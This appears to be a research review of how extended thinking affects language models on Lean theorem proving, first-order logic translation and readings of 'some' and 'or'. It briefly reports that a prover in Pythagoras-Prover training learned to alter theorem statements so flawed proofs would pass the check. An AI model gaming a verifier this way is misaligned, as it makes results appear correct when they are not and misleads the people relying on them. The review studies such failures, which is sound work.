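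Here the models seem to have thought too little. Their token use peaked at around 10% of the limit, on fairly short strings, and declined as the strings got longer. At about the same point, the visible reasoning of the GPT-4.1 models shifted from working through the rules to guessing from surface features. o3's reasoning is hidden, but its token use followed the same pattern.

Gema and colleagues found that accuracy fell with longer thinking on much simpler questions. A typical prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no thinking, but only about 85% to 90% of the time with long reasoning traces. Since the researchers set the thinking budgets, this is good evidence that the extra thinking caused the drop. But they designed the questions to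 provoke such failures, and they found no similar drop on standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K.

These losses come from models released in 2024 and 2025 and may not apply to current ones. Claude Opus 4.5, which is newer than any model in those experiments, showed only gains from thinking on Fu and colleagues' deduction problems. The link between long traces and wrong answers still appears in work from autumn 2026, but it doesn't by itself show that thinking causes the errors. Repeating the grammar and counting tests with thinking on and off would show whether thinking still causes losses in models that allow both settings.

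## Machine-checked proofs of given statements

Writing out reasoning first helps models prove theorems in Lean. In the most detailed comparison, the gain was 2 to 3 points with a single attempt and 7 to 11 points with thousands of attempts. Experiments on older provers found gains of about 2 to 4 points. Researchers supplied the formal statement in all of these tests, so the results don't measure how well models translate problems into formal statements.

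### A fixed statement

Suppose that a rectangle is 2 metres longer than it is wide and has an area of 35 square metres. A test might ask a model to prove that its perimeter is 24 metres:

```
theorem perimeter (a b : ℝ) (ha : a > 0)
    (h1 : b = a + 2) (h2 : a * b = 35) : 2 * (a + b) = 24 := by
  have width : a = 5 := by sorry
  have length : b = 7 := by linarith
  linarith
```

The test supplies the first two lines, and the model writes the rest. Each `have` line states an intermediate fact and proves it with `linarith`, a tactic (an automated procedure) for simple arithmetic. `sorry` marks a missing proof. Lean accepts the rest, so the sketch is sound, but it becomes a proof only once the model shows that a must be 5. The equations also allow a = −7, which the model has to rule out using the fact that a is positive.

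A test has to reject any proof that contains `sorry` or changes the given statement. Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Pythagoras-Prover*, count a proof only if the original statement appears in it word for word. When they checked only the proofs in their training data, the model learned to alter statements to fit flawed proofs.

With the statement fixed, the task tests reasoning in a strict form, and a lucky guess is almost impossible.

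The most widely used test is miniF2F, a set of 488 Lean statements from school mathematics and competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Researchers usually report results on the 244 statements reserved for testing, so each theorem counts for about 0.4 percentage points.

### One prover with two modes

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, trained a Lean prover that can either write a proof immediately or write a chain of thought first, depending on the prompt. They built it in two sizes, with 7 billion and 671 billion parameters. These are the results on miniF2F, where a theorem counts as solved if Lean accepts any of the attempts:

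| Size | Attempts | Without chain of thought | With chain of thought | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1 | 55.5% | 58.6% | +3.1 |
| 7B | 32 | 68.0% | 75.6% | +7.6 |
| 7B | 1,024 | 73.2% | 79.9% | +6.7 |
| 7B | 8,192 | 75.0% | 82.0% | +7.0 |
| 671B | 1 | 59.5% | 61.9% | +2.4 |
| 671B | 32 | 73.8% | 82.4% | +8.6 |
| 671B | 1,024 | 76.7% | 86.6% | +9.9 |
| 671B | 8,192 | 78.3% | 88.9% | +10.6 |

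Within each model size, using a chain of thought raised the score at every number of attempts. At one attempt, the large model without a chain of thought scored 59.5%, slightly above the small model with one, at 58.6%.

The gain from a chain of thought is small with one attempt, where scores varied by 1 to 2 points between repeated runs, but it grows with more attempts. Going from 1 attempt to 32 added 20.5 points for the large model with a chain of thought and 14.3 without. Direct attempts probably tend to succeed on the same theorems each time, while attempts with reasoning succeed on a wider range.

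The chain of thought also uses many more tokens. The small model wrote an average of 4,489 tokens per attempt with it and 443 without, and the large model wrote 6,752 and 762. One attempt with reasoning therefore uses about as many tokens as nine or ten direct attempts, which would probably prove more statements. The small model's direct score rises from 55.5% at one attempt to 68.0% at 32, so ten attempts should score somewhere in the 60s, above the 58.6% for one attempt with reasoning. Ma and colleagues also found that several short attempts did about as well on Lean proofs as one long one.

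With a larger budget, the order reverses and the models solve more theorems with reasoning. The small model's 32 attempts with a chain of thought take about 144,000 tokens per theorem and solve 75.6%. Its 8,192 direct attempts take about 3.6 million tokens, 25 times as many, and solve 75.0%. The large model solves 82.4% in 32 attempts with reasoning and 78.3% in 8,192 without. This prover therefore seems practically unable to prove some theorems unless it reasons first.

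### What the reasoning contains

The prover's training suggests that the benefit comes from planning. Ren and colleagues first had a general model, DeepSeek-V3, analyse a theorem in ordinary language and write a sketch like the one for the rectangle, with a `sorry` after each intermediate fact. A small prover then tried to fill the gaps one at a time. When it filled them all, the researchers combined the results into a complete proof and placed DeepSeek-V3's reasoning before it. They kept only theorems that the small prover had failed to prove in one go, which gave them hundreds of training examples.

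The researchers then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each proof Lean accepted and 0 otherwise. The proofs often departed from the plan in the chain of thought, so early in training the researchers also penalized proofs that left out the planned facts. They report that this made the proofs more accurate, especially for theorems that need many steps.

Both modes use the same weights, but the reinforcement learning targeted the chain-of-thought mode. The direct mode learned mainly from an earlier stage, in which the prover trained on its own successful short proofs. Part of the gain may therefore come from the extra training of the chain-of-thought mode and not from the reasoning text.

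A second problem, with the opposite effect, is that the large model's baseline isn't free of reasoning. Without a chain of thought, the model often put short comments that resemble reasoning in its Lean code. Even a proof without comments gives the model some sequential steps.

On harder tests, the results depend on model size. ProofNet covers undergraduate mathematics, and PutnamBench uses problems from the Putnam, a difficult North American undergraduate competition. Both rows show results after 1,024 attempts.

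| Test | 7B, without | 7B, with | 671B, without | 671B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofNet (186 problems) | 24.7% | 29.6% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| PutnamBench (658 problems) | 23 solved | 11 solved | 16 solved | 49 solved |

On PutnamBench, the chain of thought tripled the large model's total but halved the small one's. The small model's direct mode solved 13 problems that the large model missed, and Ren and colleagues noticed that it often used two rarely used library items concerning the sizes of finite sets. Without those 13 problems, its total would be 10, about the same as with a chain of thought. The small model's drop is therefore weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. A cluster of surprising proofs that use the same trick is worth rechecking in another version of Lean, since a fault in the checking software can be mistaken for a new skill.

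### Reasoning switched off or never trained

In *MA-LoT*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller experiment to try to separate the effect of writing out the reasoning from the effect of learning to reason. They trained an older prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, in three stages. First it learned to write long reasoning in ordinary language, from 126,000 general questions and answers. Then it learned from Lean proofs, with an instruction not to reason and a placeholder sentence where the reasoning would go. Finally, it learned to correct faulty proofs in the same format. At test time they switched the reasoning on, although none of the Lean examples had contained any.

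Each version had 64 attempts at the 244 miniF2F theorems:

| Version | Theorems solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 113 | 46.31% |
| After general reasoning training | 114 | 46.72% |
| After Lean proofs as well | 122 | 50.00% |
| After corrections as well (final model) | 126 | 51.64% |
| Final model, reasoning switched off | 120 | 49.18% |
| Separate model trained without reasoning | 118 | 48.36% |

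Because the weights are the same, the drop from 51.64% to 49.18% isolates the effect of writing out the reasoning at test time. Wang and colleagues say that without an explicit plan, the model could no longer finish some proofs by induction. The model practised Lean only with its reasoning off, which biases the comparison in the opposite direction from DeepSeek-Prover-V2's training, but it still did better with reasoning on.

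The 48.36% is meant to show what the Lean data achieves without any training in reasoning, but the eight-theorem gap between this model and the final one can't isolate the value of that training. The gap also includes the effect of reasoning at test time, and the two models differ in other ways. The separate model started from a different version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which had already been through reinforcement learning. It also seems to have missed the training on corrections, which raised the main model's total by four theorems.

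Both gaps are small. Switching reasoning off reduced the number of theorems proved by six, and the totals don't show how many theorems were proved in only one of the two settings. If 12 theorems were proved only with reasoning and 6 only without it, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that long reasoning plays a crucial role in proving theorems in Lean, but a difference of six theorems is too small to support that conclusion.

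General reasoning training let the model prove only one more theorem until it had also been trained on Lean proofs. This suggests that reasoning at length in English is of little use to a model that can't turn its plan into valid Lean.

### Guidance from an informal solution

*FormalMATH* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a ready-made solution in ordinary language helps a model more than its own planning alone. It used two versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, one trained on example proofs and one trained further with reinforcement learning. The models wrote the proof directly, with their own chain of thought between the lines of Lean, or with both that chain of thought and a solution to guide them. The table gives the share of 425 problems solved within 3,200 attempts.

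| Version | Direct proof | Own chain of thought | Guided by a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example proofs only | 47.0% | 50.6% | 49.2% |
| With reinforcement learning | 49.8% | 51.7% | 51.2% |

The models' own chain of thought did best in both cases, beating direct proofs by 3.6 and 1.9 points. The researchers chose the problems so that the second version could solve about half of them in a limited number of attempts. That keeps the direct scores near 50%, and most of any gain has to come from problems that were already hard for the model.

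The results are milder than the inverse relationship between guidance and success that Yu and colleagues describe in their abstract. Guided proofs did better than direct proofs for both versions, and they solved only about six fewer problems than the models' own reasoning for one version and two fewer for the other. But the guided text was much less predictable to the model. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for each token, averaged 5.07, compared with 1.93 for the model's own chain of thought.

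The paper illustrates the failure of guidance with the theorem that no integers x and y satisfy x³ + y⁴ = 7. A standard way to prove such a theorem is to compare the remainders when both sides are divided by some number. If the left side can never have the same remainder as the right, there is no solution.

The guided proof uses remainders after division by 7. Its claims are that x³ can leave only 0, 1 and 6, that y⁴ can leave only 0, 1 and 2, and that no combination works. Lean rejected the proof. According to Yu and colleagues, the outline was essentially correct but omitted the separate cases that Lean's tactics need to reach a contradiction.

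The outline is wrong. It misses the remainder 4, which 3⁴ = 81 leaves when divided by 7. More seriously, comparing remainders on division by 7 can't produce a contradiction, because both sides leave remainder 0 when x and y are both 0. Spelling out every case would have exposed the mistake but not fixed the proof.

Without the outline, the model divided by 13 instead. Cubes then leave remainders of 0, 1, 5, 8 or 12, and fourth powers leave remainders of 0, 1, 3 or 9. None of the 20 combinations leaves a remainder of 7, and the model used Lean to check them all in its proof.

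The example is therefore evidence that a bad solution can mislead a prover, but not that informal guidance is generally harmful. The theorem is true, so final-answer scoring would have given both arguments full marks.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 also learned from informal plans, and in its case they seem to have helped. One difference is that its training examples included only plans whose steps had all passed Lean's checks. Informal guidance may be most useful when it is broken into claims that Lean can check one by one.

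### Plans and error messages in newer models

Besides thinking before it writes a proof, a model can use extra tokens to submit a proof, read Lean's error messages and try again. Wang and colleagues' model solved 127 theorems with 128 fresh attempts. It solved 133 with 64 fresh attempts and two rounds of corrections, which used about as many tokens. That gain of six theorems is as large as the gain from switching reasoning on.

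*VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied error messages with two current general models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Each model first attempted five proofs of every miniF2F theorem. Haiku solved 175 theorems and Luna solved 149. The researchers then tried four methods on the remaining theorems.

| Method | Added by Haiku (of 69 left) | Added by Luna (of 95 left) |
|---|---|---|
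| Sketch the proof first, without seeing Lean's errors | 2 | 4 |
| Reflect in words on the errors, then rewrite | 30 | 37 |
| Write one step at a time, seeing Lean's response | 34 | 44 |
| VERITAS: keep the steps Lean accepted and continue from there | 37 | 53 |

Planning without feedback added almost nothing here. Acharya and colleagues rebuilt the first three methods themselves, so the original systems might do better, but the gap is very large. Many of the rejected proofs apparently had a workable plan and one bad step. A program completed 10 of Haiku's proofs and 17 of Luna's by trying standard tactics, without calling the model again.

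One of the theorems states that if a number greater than 10 is both a square and a cube, it must be at least 64. All five of Haiku's first attempts failed at the same step because they used a tactic that couldn't prove that t is less than 4 if t³ is less than 64. On the next attempt, the model saw the error and proved the step another way. Other proofs failed because they cited a library fact that doesn't exist. Lean immediately reports a misremembered name, which further thinking may not catch.

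Error messages are less useful when the plan for the proof is wrong. Leang and colleagues describe a Putnam problem on which Goedel-Prover-V2 kept the same flawed argument when it tried to correct its proof, while fresh attempts by their own prover succeeded.

The VERITAS experiment has no condition with thinking off, so it doesn't measure the effect of thinking. In the first round, Haiku's replies averaged about 3,000 tokens, far more than five short proofs should need, so the model was probably thinking before it answered. Users can turn thinking off in Claude Haiku 5.5, so the same setup could be run on a current model with and without thinking.

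The miniF2F benchmark may no longer be the best choice for measuring the gain from extended thinking. The larger Pythagoras-Prover model, with 32 billion parameters, solves 93.0% of it with 2,048 attempts per theorem. Leang and colleagues found that four recent provers all solved the same 83.2% of the theorems, and that there were only 22 of the 244 that none of them solved. Acharya and colleagues report that several of the statements are false or trivial as written in Lean. When Leang and colleagues altered the statements, every prover they tested did worse, and their own best model fell from 89.8% to 85.0% with 32 attempts per theorem. The altered statements may be harder, but some provers may also partly remember the originals. Because a remembered proof needs little thinking, this would make the measured gain too small.

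PutnamBench leaves more room for improvement. Pythagoras-Prover solves 93 of its 672 problems, writing about 18,700 tokens per attempt. Here too, there is no result without thinking to compare this with.

The leading AI systems now prove research-level theorems in Lean that are far harder than anything in these benchmarks. These results also lack a comparison without thinking, so they don't measure how much of the systems' success depends on it.

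## Translating sentences into first-order logic

Thinking seems to add little when a model translates single sentences into first-order logic using predicates supplied in the prompt. In the cleanest experiment, two Qwen3 models translated equally well on average with and without thinking. Thinking helped the larger model compare finished formulas, but it made the smaller one worse at some of the hardest comparisons. The experiment could have missed a gain in translation, because the models wrote out some reasoning in both modes and some of the reference formulas were wrong. There is much less evidence on whether thinking helps a model choose good predicates.

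### The vocabulary and the formula

Brunello and colleagues call the choice of vocabulary ontology extraction and the writing of the formula logical translation.

The first step often has several good answers. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, give three translations of "Every student passed some exam":

- ∀x(Student(x) → ∃y(Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y)))
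- ∀x(Student(x) → PassedSomeExam(x))
- ∀x(Student(x) → ∃y∃g(Exam(y) ∧ Grade(x, y, g) ∧ Sufficient(g)))

All three are correct, but they suit different texts. The second cannot represent which exam a student passed, and only the third can represent grades.

An equivalence test needs a shared vocabulary, so Brunello and colleagues supply one and test only the second step. They use Z3 to check whether ¬(φ ↔ ψ) can be true, where φ is the reference formula and ψ is the model's, and the translation passes if it can't. Testing this step alone is also useful in practice because experts in a field can often define the vocabulary once and reuse it.

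### Truth tables and word overlap

Some older tests let the model choose its own predicates and then estimated how similar its formula was to the reference. MALLS, a dataset of 28,000 sentences and formulas that GPT-4 wrote, comes with a score of this kind, based on truth tables. Brunello and colleagues show what is wrong with it using the sentence "Every country located in EU is an EU country". Suppose that the first formula below is the reference and the second is the model's translation:

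∀x((Country(x) ∧ InEU(x)) → EUCountry(x))

∀y(CountryInEU(y) → EUCountry(y))

Both are reasonable translations. The scoring program matches InEU with CountryInEU and EUCountry with itself, which leaves Country unmatched. It then ignores the quantifiers and treats Country, EUCountry and the matched pair as three statements that are each true or false, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations. The formulas agree in seven of them. They disagree when Country and EUCountry are false but InEU and CountryInEU are true, because the reference is then true (its condition is false) and the translation is false. A correct translation therefore scores only 87.5%, even though this combination is impossible, since any country in the EU is a country.

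The same score can be far too high. It ignores quantifiers, so a model loses no points for writing "there exists" instead of "for all". *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs* (Vossel, Mossakowski and Gehrke, 2025) describes a problem that arises even without quantifiers. If the reference is A ∧ B ∧ C ∧ D, the partly correct answer A ∧ B agrees with it in 13 of 16 combinations of truth values and scores 81%. A formula that is always false scores higher, at 94%, because it agrees in 15 of 16.

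MALLS also uses BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts the short runs of words or symbols that two texts share. The EU translation scores only about 0.18 out of 1, mostly because it uses different names.

Brunello and colleagues applied both kinds of scoring to the same translations. The average truth-table score was between 91% and 94% for every model and dataset, while the share of translations judged equivalent to the reference using Z3 ranged from 72% to 94%. The truth-table score would therefore probably not show a modest gain from extended thinking.

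### Translating, selecting and ranking

Brunello and colleagues used two datasets. The first has 159 sentences about the size, shape and position of blocks, from exercises that accompany a logic textbook. The exercise files have never been public, so models are less likely to have memorized them. The second has 1,565 premises from FOLIO's training stories, excluding those whose formulas use an exclusive "or". The researchers wrote one vocabulary for the block sentences and a separate one for each FOLIO story. The block sentences have more complex formulas, with 48% containing at least three connectives or quantifiers, compared with 23% in FOLIO.

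A model could translate a sentence correctly because it remembers the answer or because it converts the words mechanically. To check for this, the researchers added two tests with newly generated formulas:

- **Translation:** the model gets a sentence and a vocabulary and writes the formula.
- **Selection:** the model picks the correct formula from a list that also contains up to eight altered copies. Each copy has one change, such as "or" for "and", "there exists" for "for all", or an extra "not".
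- **Ranking:** the model orders seven formulas by how close they are to the sentence. The list contains the correct formula, an equivalent one in a different form, three altered copies and two versions of the negation.

In the ranking test, the two correct formulas should come first and the two negations last. One negation simply has a "not" in front of the whole formula. The other is harder to recognize, because the "not" has moved inside. For "Tom likes every cat that is red", it is

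∃x(Cat(x) ∧ Red(x) ∧ ¬Like(Tom, x))

which means that there is a red cat Tom doesn't like. A random order would put both pairs in the right place only once in 210 tries. The researchers also ran the selection and ranking tests with the formulas turned into stilted English. They repeated every prompt five times, changing only the random seed.

### Two Qwen3 models with thinking on and off

With thinking on, Qwen3-8B translated 84% of the block sentences and 72% of the FOLIO sentences correctly. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, scored 85% and 74%. Brunello and colleagues report that average accuracy was identical with thinking off. They don't give separate figures for thinking off or say how many translations changed, so gains and losses may have cancelled out.

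Selection and ranking did change. These are the results for the versions with formulas:

| Test | Sentences | 8B, off | 8B, on | 30B, off | 30B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | blocks | 97% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| Selection | FOLIO | 94% | 92% | 93% | 94% |
| Ranking: correct pair first | blocks | 79% | 79% | 84% | 91% |
| Ranking: correct pair first | FOLIO | 84% | 85% | 86% | 90% |
| Ranking: negations last | blocks | 62% | 56% | 56% | 62% |
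| Ranking: negations last | FOLIO | 71% | 64% | 68% | 72% |
| Ranking: both | blocks | 51% | 46% | 50% | 57% |
| Ranking: both | FOLIO | 62% | 57% | 60% | 66% |

Thinking improved all of the larger model's ranking scores by 4 to 7 points. The paper's text gives the largest gain as 6 points, but its tables show 7. Selection scores had little room to improve because both models already scored above 90% without thinking.

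The paper calls the smaller model's changes marginal, but thinking lowered every ranking score that involved negations by 5 to 7 points. The 7-point loss on FOLIO's 1,565 sentences is about four standard errors, even without the added precision of pairing, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The differences on the 159 block sentences are much less certain, because even the 7-point gains are only between one and two standard errors by the same calculation.

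Ranking seven formulas takes many more steps than translating one sentence, because the model has to work out what each formula means and notice when two that look different are equivalent. The larger model's results therefore fit the prediction that thinking helps most with long chains of dependent steps, but the smaller model's losses don't. The smaller model may have made more mistakes as its reasoning got longer, or some of its traces may have hit a token limit. The paper lists token limits only for the OpenAI models.

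### Reasons the test could miss a gain

The models in this comparison probably produced an ordinary chain of thought even in no-thinking mode, because Brunello and colleagues prompted every model to reason step by step, and the output format they describe has a field for written reasoning before the field for the answer. The equal translation scores suggest that a thinking trace adds little to a short visible explanation, but they don't show how well the models would translate with no written reasoning. The difference between some written reasoning and none could be considerable, as it was for the open-ended questions in Lei and colleagues' experiments.

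The reference formulas are a second problem. Brunello and colleagues examined 302 FOLIO sentences that GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini got wrong in all five runs, and found that the reference itself was wrong in 93 cases. For "Each building is tall", it said that no building is tall. For "Some musicians love music", it was

∃x(Musician(x) → Love(x, music))

This formula is true if the world contains anything that isn't a musician, such as a teapot. The model o3-mini correctly wrote "and" instead of the arrow, but the test marked its answer wrong.

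The 93 errors are about 6% of the dataset, but this is a minimum because the researchers checked only sentences that both models always missed. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) later checked all 275 items in FOLIO's validation set and found faulty formulas in 117, or 42.5%. Many of these items are whole stories of about six sentences, and a story counts as faulty if even one of its formulas is wrong. If each faulty item contains one wrong formula, then 117 of roughly 640 formulas are wrong, and a perfect translator would score only about 82% against the original references. On that estimate, o3-mini's 80% on the training stories is close to the maximum.

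MALLS is no better. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* reports wrong formulas for 42 of the 100 test sentences its two reviewers checked, although people had supposedly verified the formulas already. One cause is that the original checkers' instructions allowed either quantifier when a sentence contained no explicit "every" or "some", so "A turtle has a shell and can swim" could become a claim about a single turtle.

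When a reference is wrong, a correct translation is marked wrong with or without thinking, so the measured gain from thinking is smaller than the true gain. If 18% of the references are wrong, a true gain of 5 points is measured as about 4. Ambiguous sentences cause a similar problem because each has only one reference. The reviewers found more than one defensible reading for 17.8% of the FOLIO items and 51% of the MALLS sentences. Thinking can also change which reading a model chooses, as Kou and colleagues found for "some" and "or".

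The same reviewers corrected the formulas and tested three models again:

| Model | Thinking | FOLIO, original | FOLIO, corrected | MALLS, original | MALLS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | on | 50.9% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | on | 47.5% | 58.5% | 52.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | none | 48.4% | 61.5% | 49.0% | 68.0% |

Correcting the errors in the FOLIO references increased Gemma's lead from about 3 points to 13. Such errors could also hide a real effect of extended thinking, and nobody seems to have repeated the Qwen3 comparison with corrected references.

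The table doesn't isolate the effect of thinking, because the models also differ in many other ways. Qwen3 did no better than GPT-4o-mini on the corrected data even with thinking on, but truncation may have lowered its score. The researchers limited its output to 2,500 tokens, or 8,000 on a retry, while they gave Gemma 8,000 and 13,000 to make room for its longer traces.

In the 2025 tests, o3-mini outperformed GPT-4o-mini, but this is also weak evidence that extended thinking helps, because the two models were trained differently. The lead was 10 points in translating the block sentences and 7 on FOLIO. In the ranking test on FOLIO formulas, o3-mini placed both pairs correctly 82% of the time, against 44% for GPT-4o-mini.

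### When models choose their own predicates

Most practical uses of translation start without a vocabulary, so the model has to invent one. Vossel and colleagues tested this on 9,990 sentences from MALLS and a similar dataset, Willow. They used Z3 to compare the formulas with the references, first as written and then after a program paired predicates with similar spellings. DeepSeek-R1 scored 18.1% as written and 30.5% after the pairing, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 15.5% and 23.2%. R1's lead therefore grew from about 3 points to about 7 once small differences in naming no longer mattered. Here too, the two models differ in training as well as in thinking.

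Supplying the predicates made a much larger difference. Vossel and colleagues trained Flan-T5-XXL, an older 11-billion-parameter Google model, on the same kind of data. It scored 38.8% with its own predicates, 54.8% after the pairing, and 70.3% when it was trained and tested with a list of the right ones. The improvement from 38.8% to 54.8% comes mostly from accepting different names for the same predicate, such as HasSpikySkin where the reference has SpikySkin.

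Vossel and colleagues also observed that reasoning sometimes replaced a correct formula with a wrong one. They don't report how often this happened, so it is unclear whether reasoning corrects more formulas than it spoils.

Names cause similar trouble in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" and is common in specifications for machines and software. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o had to use names defined in the context. Only 8.3% of its formulas were equivalent to the reference, rising to 14.7% with five examples in the prompt. Its main mistake was using names that didn't match the context or didn't exist. GPT-4o has no thinking mode, so this result doesn't show whether thinking would help. An exact test of equivalence doesn't work when models may invent the names, so *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) uses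 another language model as the judge, which is more flexible but can make mistakes.

According to Brunello and colleagues' survey, no existing work scores the quality of a vocabulary directly. An indirect test is whether a model uses its own predicates consistently. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) points out that if a model writes "like" in one formula and "likes" in the next, a solver treats them as unrelated. The solver then can't prove a valid argument that depends on the two matching.

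Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, ran a test of this kind on 500 syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. A Qwen3 model translated one sentence at a time and could see the predicates it had already used. A theorem prover then decided whether the argument was valid. The researchers compared the Thinking and Instruct versions of two models:

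| Model | Instruct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 77.8% | 91.4% |

The 14-point gap for the larger model is far too big to be chance, but the two versions were trained separately. The larger Instruct model also did much worse than the small one, which is odd and suggests a quirk of that model or its setup.

Bad translations may have caused the larger Instruct model's errors. The paper's "content effect" averages the differences in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments and between plausible and implausible ones. The model's value was 21 points, which, together with its accuracy, would be consistent with judging almost all the invalid arguments correctly but only about 57% of the valid ones. Bad translations would produce this pattern because the prover can't prove a valid conclusion if the predicates don't match. The small Thinking model made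 one of its few clear errors this way, inventing the predicate "noncomputer" where it should have written ¬computer.

For the 4B model, notation mattered much more than whether the Thinking or Instruct version was used. When Kartáč and colleagues asked the Thinking version to write formulas in the prover's own syntax instead of LaTeX, which is common in training data, its accuracy fell from 95.8% to 86.0%. About 18% of the formulas in the prover's syntax contained syntax errors.

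Another approach, used in Putra, Basuki and colleagues' *NL2Logic* (2026), is to have a program organize the steps. The program prompts the model for the outermost quantifier or connective in a sentence, then sends the remaining parts back one at a time. Ordinary code assembles the pieces into a formula. Across twelve models with up to 27 billion parameters, this raised accuracy by an average of 30% over a method that only forced the output to follow the grammar of logic. The gain suggests that smaller models benefit from breaking a sentence down in stages. However, accuracy was based on the verdicts the formulas led to, not on what the formulas meant.

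## How thinking changes the reading of "some", "or" and "all"

With thinking on, most of the open models tested more often read "some" and "or" as a logician would, taking "some" to mean "at least one, perhaps all" and "or" to mean "one or both". Thinking also makes several Qwen3 models less likely to infer from "all A are B" that any A exists. Researchers measured these changes by having models answer multiple-choice questions and judge arguments. They did not score formulas, so the effect on formalization is an inference.

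### Two readings, two formulas

A teacher says "Some students passed." Most listeners conclude that not all of them did, since a teacher who knew that everyone had passed would have said so. Linguists call this kind of inference an implicature: the speaker conveys something without stating it. Strictly, the sentence is still true if every student passed. The strict reading in first-order logic is

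∃x(Student(x) ∧ Passed(x))

and the everyday reading adds a student who didn't pass:

∃x(Student(x) ∧ Passed(x)) ∧ ∃x(Student(x) ∧ ¬Passed(x))

"Or" works the same way. "Ann will bring cake or wine" is Cake ∨ Wine on the strict, inclusive reading, which allows her to bring both. The everyday, exclusive reading is (Cake ∨ Wine) ∧ ¬(Cake ∧ Wine).

The strict and everyday formulas aren't equivalent, so a model fails an equivalence test if it picks a different reading from the reference. The references are also inconsistent. According to *FOLIO* (2022), which introduced the dataset of the same name, the dataset's writers used "either … or" for the exclusive sense, but a plain "or" could have either sense, and the model had to work out which. *LINC* (2023), which combined language models with a theorem prover, found no consistent pattern in how FOLIO's formulas render "either x or y". When Brunello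 and colleagues corrected the dataset, they treated "either … or" as exclusive by convention and flagged such sentences as ambiguous.

### Changing only the thinking

Kou and colleagues tested which reading 40 open and seven closed reasoning models choose. In a typical question, the model sees a speaker's sentence, "Some teenagers criticize Guy", and has to say whether it would conclude that the speaker believes "Not all teenagers criticize Guy". "Yes" reflects the everyday reading and "no" the strict one.

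The weights stayed fixed. The models answered with thinking off, with thinking stopped at a set budget, or with natural thinking, which ran until the model finished or reached 8,192 tokens. For models without a switch, the researchers forced an empty thinking block or compared low effort with high. They calculated R, the share of valid answers that take the everyday reading, averaged over all items. The effect of thinking is then

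ΔR = R(natural thinking) − R(thinking off)

A negative value means thinking made the model stricter. In one run, Qwen3-32B chose the everyday reading of "some" 65% of the time without thinking and 15% with it.

The table gives ΔR in percentage points for seven models, in two answer formats. An asterisk marks yes/no results whose 95% interval includes zero.

| Model | Settings compared | "some", yes/no | "or", yes/no | "some", three-way | "or", three-way |
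|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | off, on | −28.2 | −36.4 | −34.0 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | off, on | −51.3 | −46.5 | −38.0 | −19.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | off, on | −16.7* | −22.2 | −1.2 | −3.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | low, high effort | −30.8 | −24.7 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5 | minimal, high effort | −20.6 | −18.8 | −6.2 | −11.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | off, on | +8.9 | +1.9* | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | off, on | +21.2 | +10.6* | −5.1 | −15.6 |

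Of the 40 open models, 30 became stricter, four became less strict, five showed no clear change, and one shifted only in the yes/no format. The criterion for counting a shift was a little lenient, because a change on either word was enough and the researchers didn't correct for multiple tests. But the main result held up on larger sets with 300 items per word, where 47 of 48 changes remained significant after correction and Qwen3-32B's shifts grew slightly, to −55.6 and −52.7 points.

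The yes/no format makes a model look stricter if it simply says "no" more often after thinking. This matters for Qwen3-8B because, when the researchers reworded the question so that "no" was the everyday answer, thinking raised the share of everyday readings by 22.7 points from near zero.

They therefore added a three-way format, in which the model assumes that the first sentence is true and decides whether the second must be true, may be true or false, or must be false. Of the 24 models that took the full sets in this format, 21 still became stricter on at least one word. This format avoids the problem with "yes" and "no", but it also makes the question more like a logic problem. "May be true or false" is the correct answer in logic, so a model that moves towards it may just be doing the task better. Some models rarely chose the everyday reading in this format even without thinking, which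 may be why changes like gpt-oss-20b's are so small.

Thinking made Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose the everyday reading of "some" more often in the yes/no format, by 21 points, but less often in the three-way format. Much of the rise seems to come from a greater tendency to answer "yes". Thinking also raised Sonnet's rate of "yes" answers when the researchers removed the speaker's sentence.

DeepSeek-V4 also moved towards the everyday reading of "some", by 8.9 points in the Pro version and 16.9 in the Flash version. Kou and colleagues tested the model only in the yes/no format, so the same explanation could apply. The shift could also be real, since Claude Opus 4.8 moved slightly towards the everyday reading even with the question reversed.

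Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*. They asked models whether a "some, but not all" interpretation was true for 46 sentences with "some" from recorded telephone conversations. Qwen3-14B accepted it for 89% of the sentences without thinking and 59% with up to 512 tokens of thinking. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 80% to 67%, while Qwen3-32B's hardly changed. The human ratings favoured the interpretation every time.

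Thinking mostly helped when the speaker took back the implication, for example by adding "I think they all do that now". With thinking, Qwen3-14B lowered its confidence in "not all" for 98% of the sentences, up from 67% without it. Some of the high scores without thinking may reflect a tendency to accept "some, but not all" statements regardless of context, because Qwen3-14B accepted every one of them even when it wasn't shown what the speaker said.

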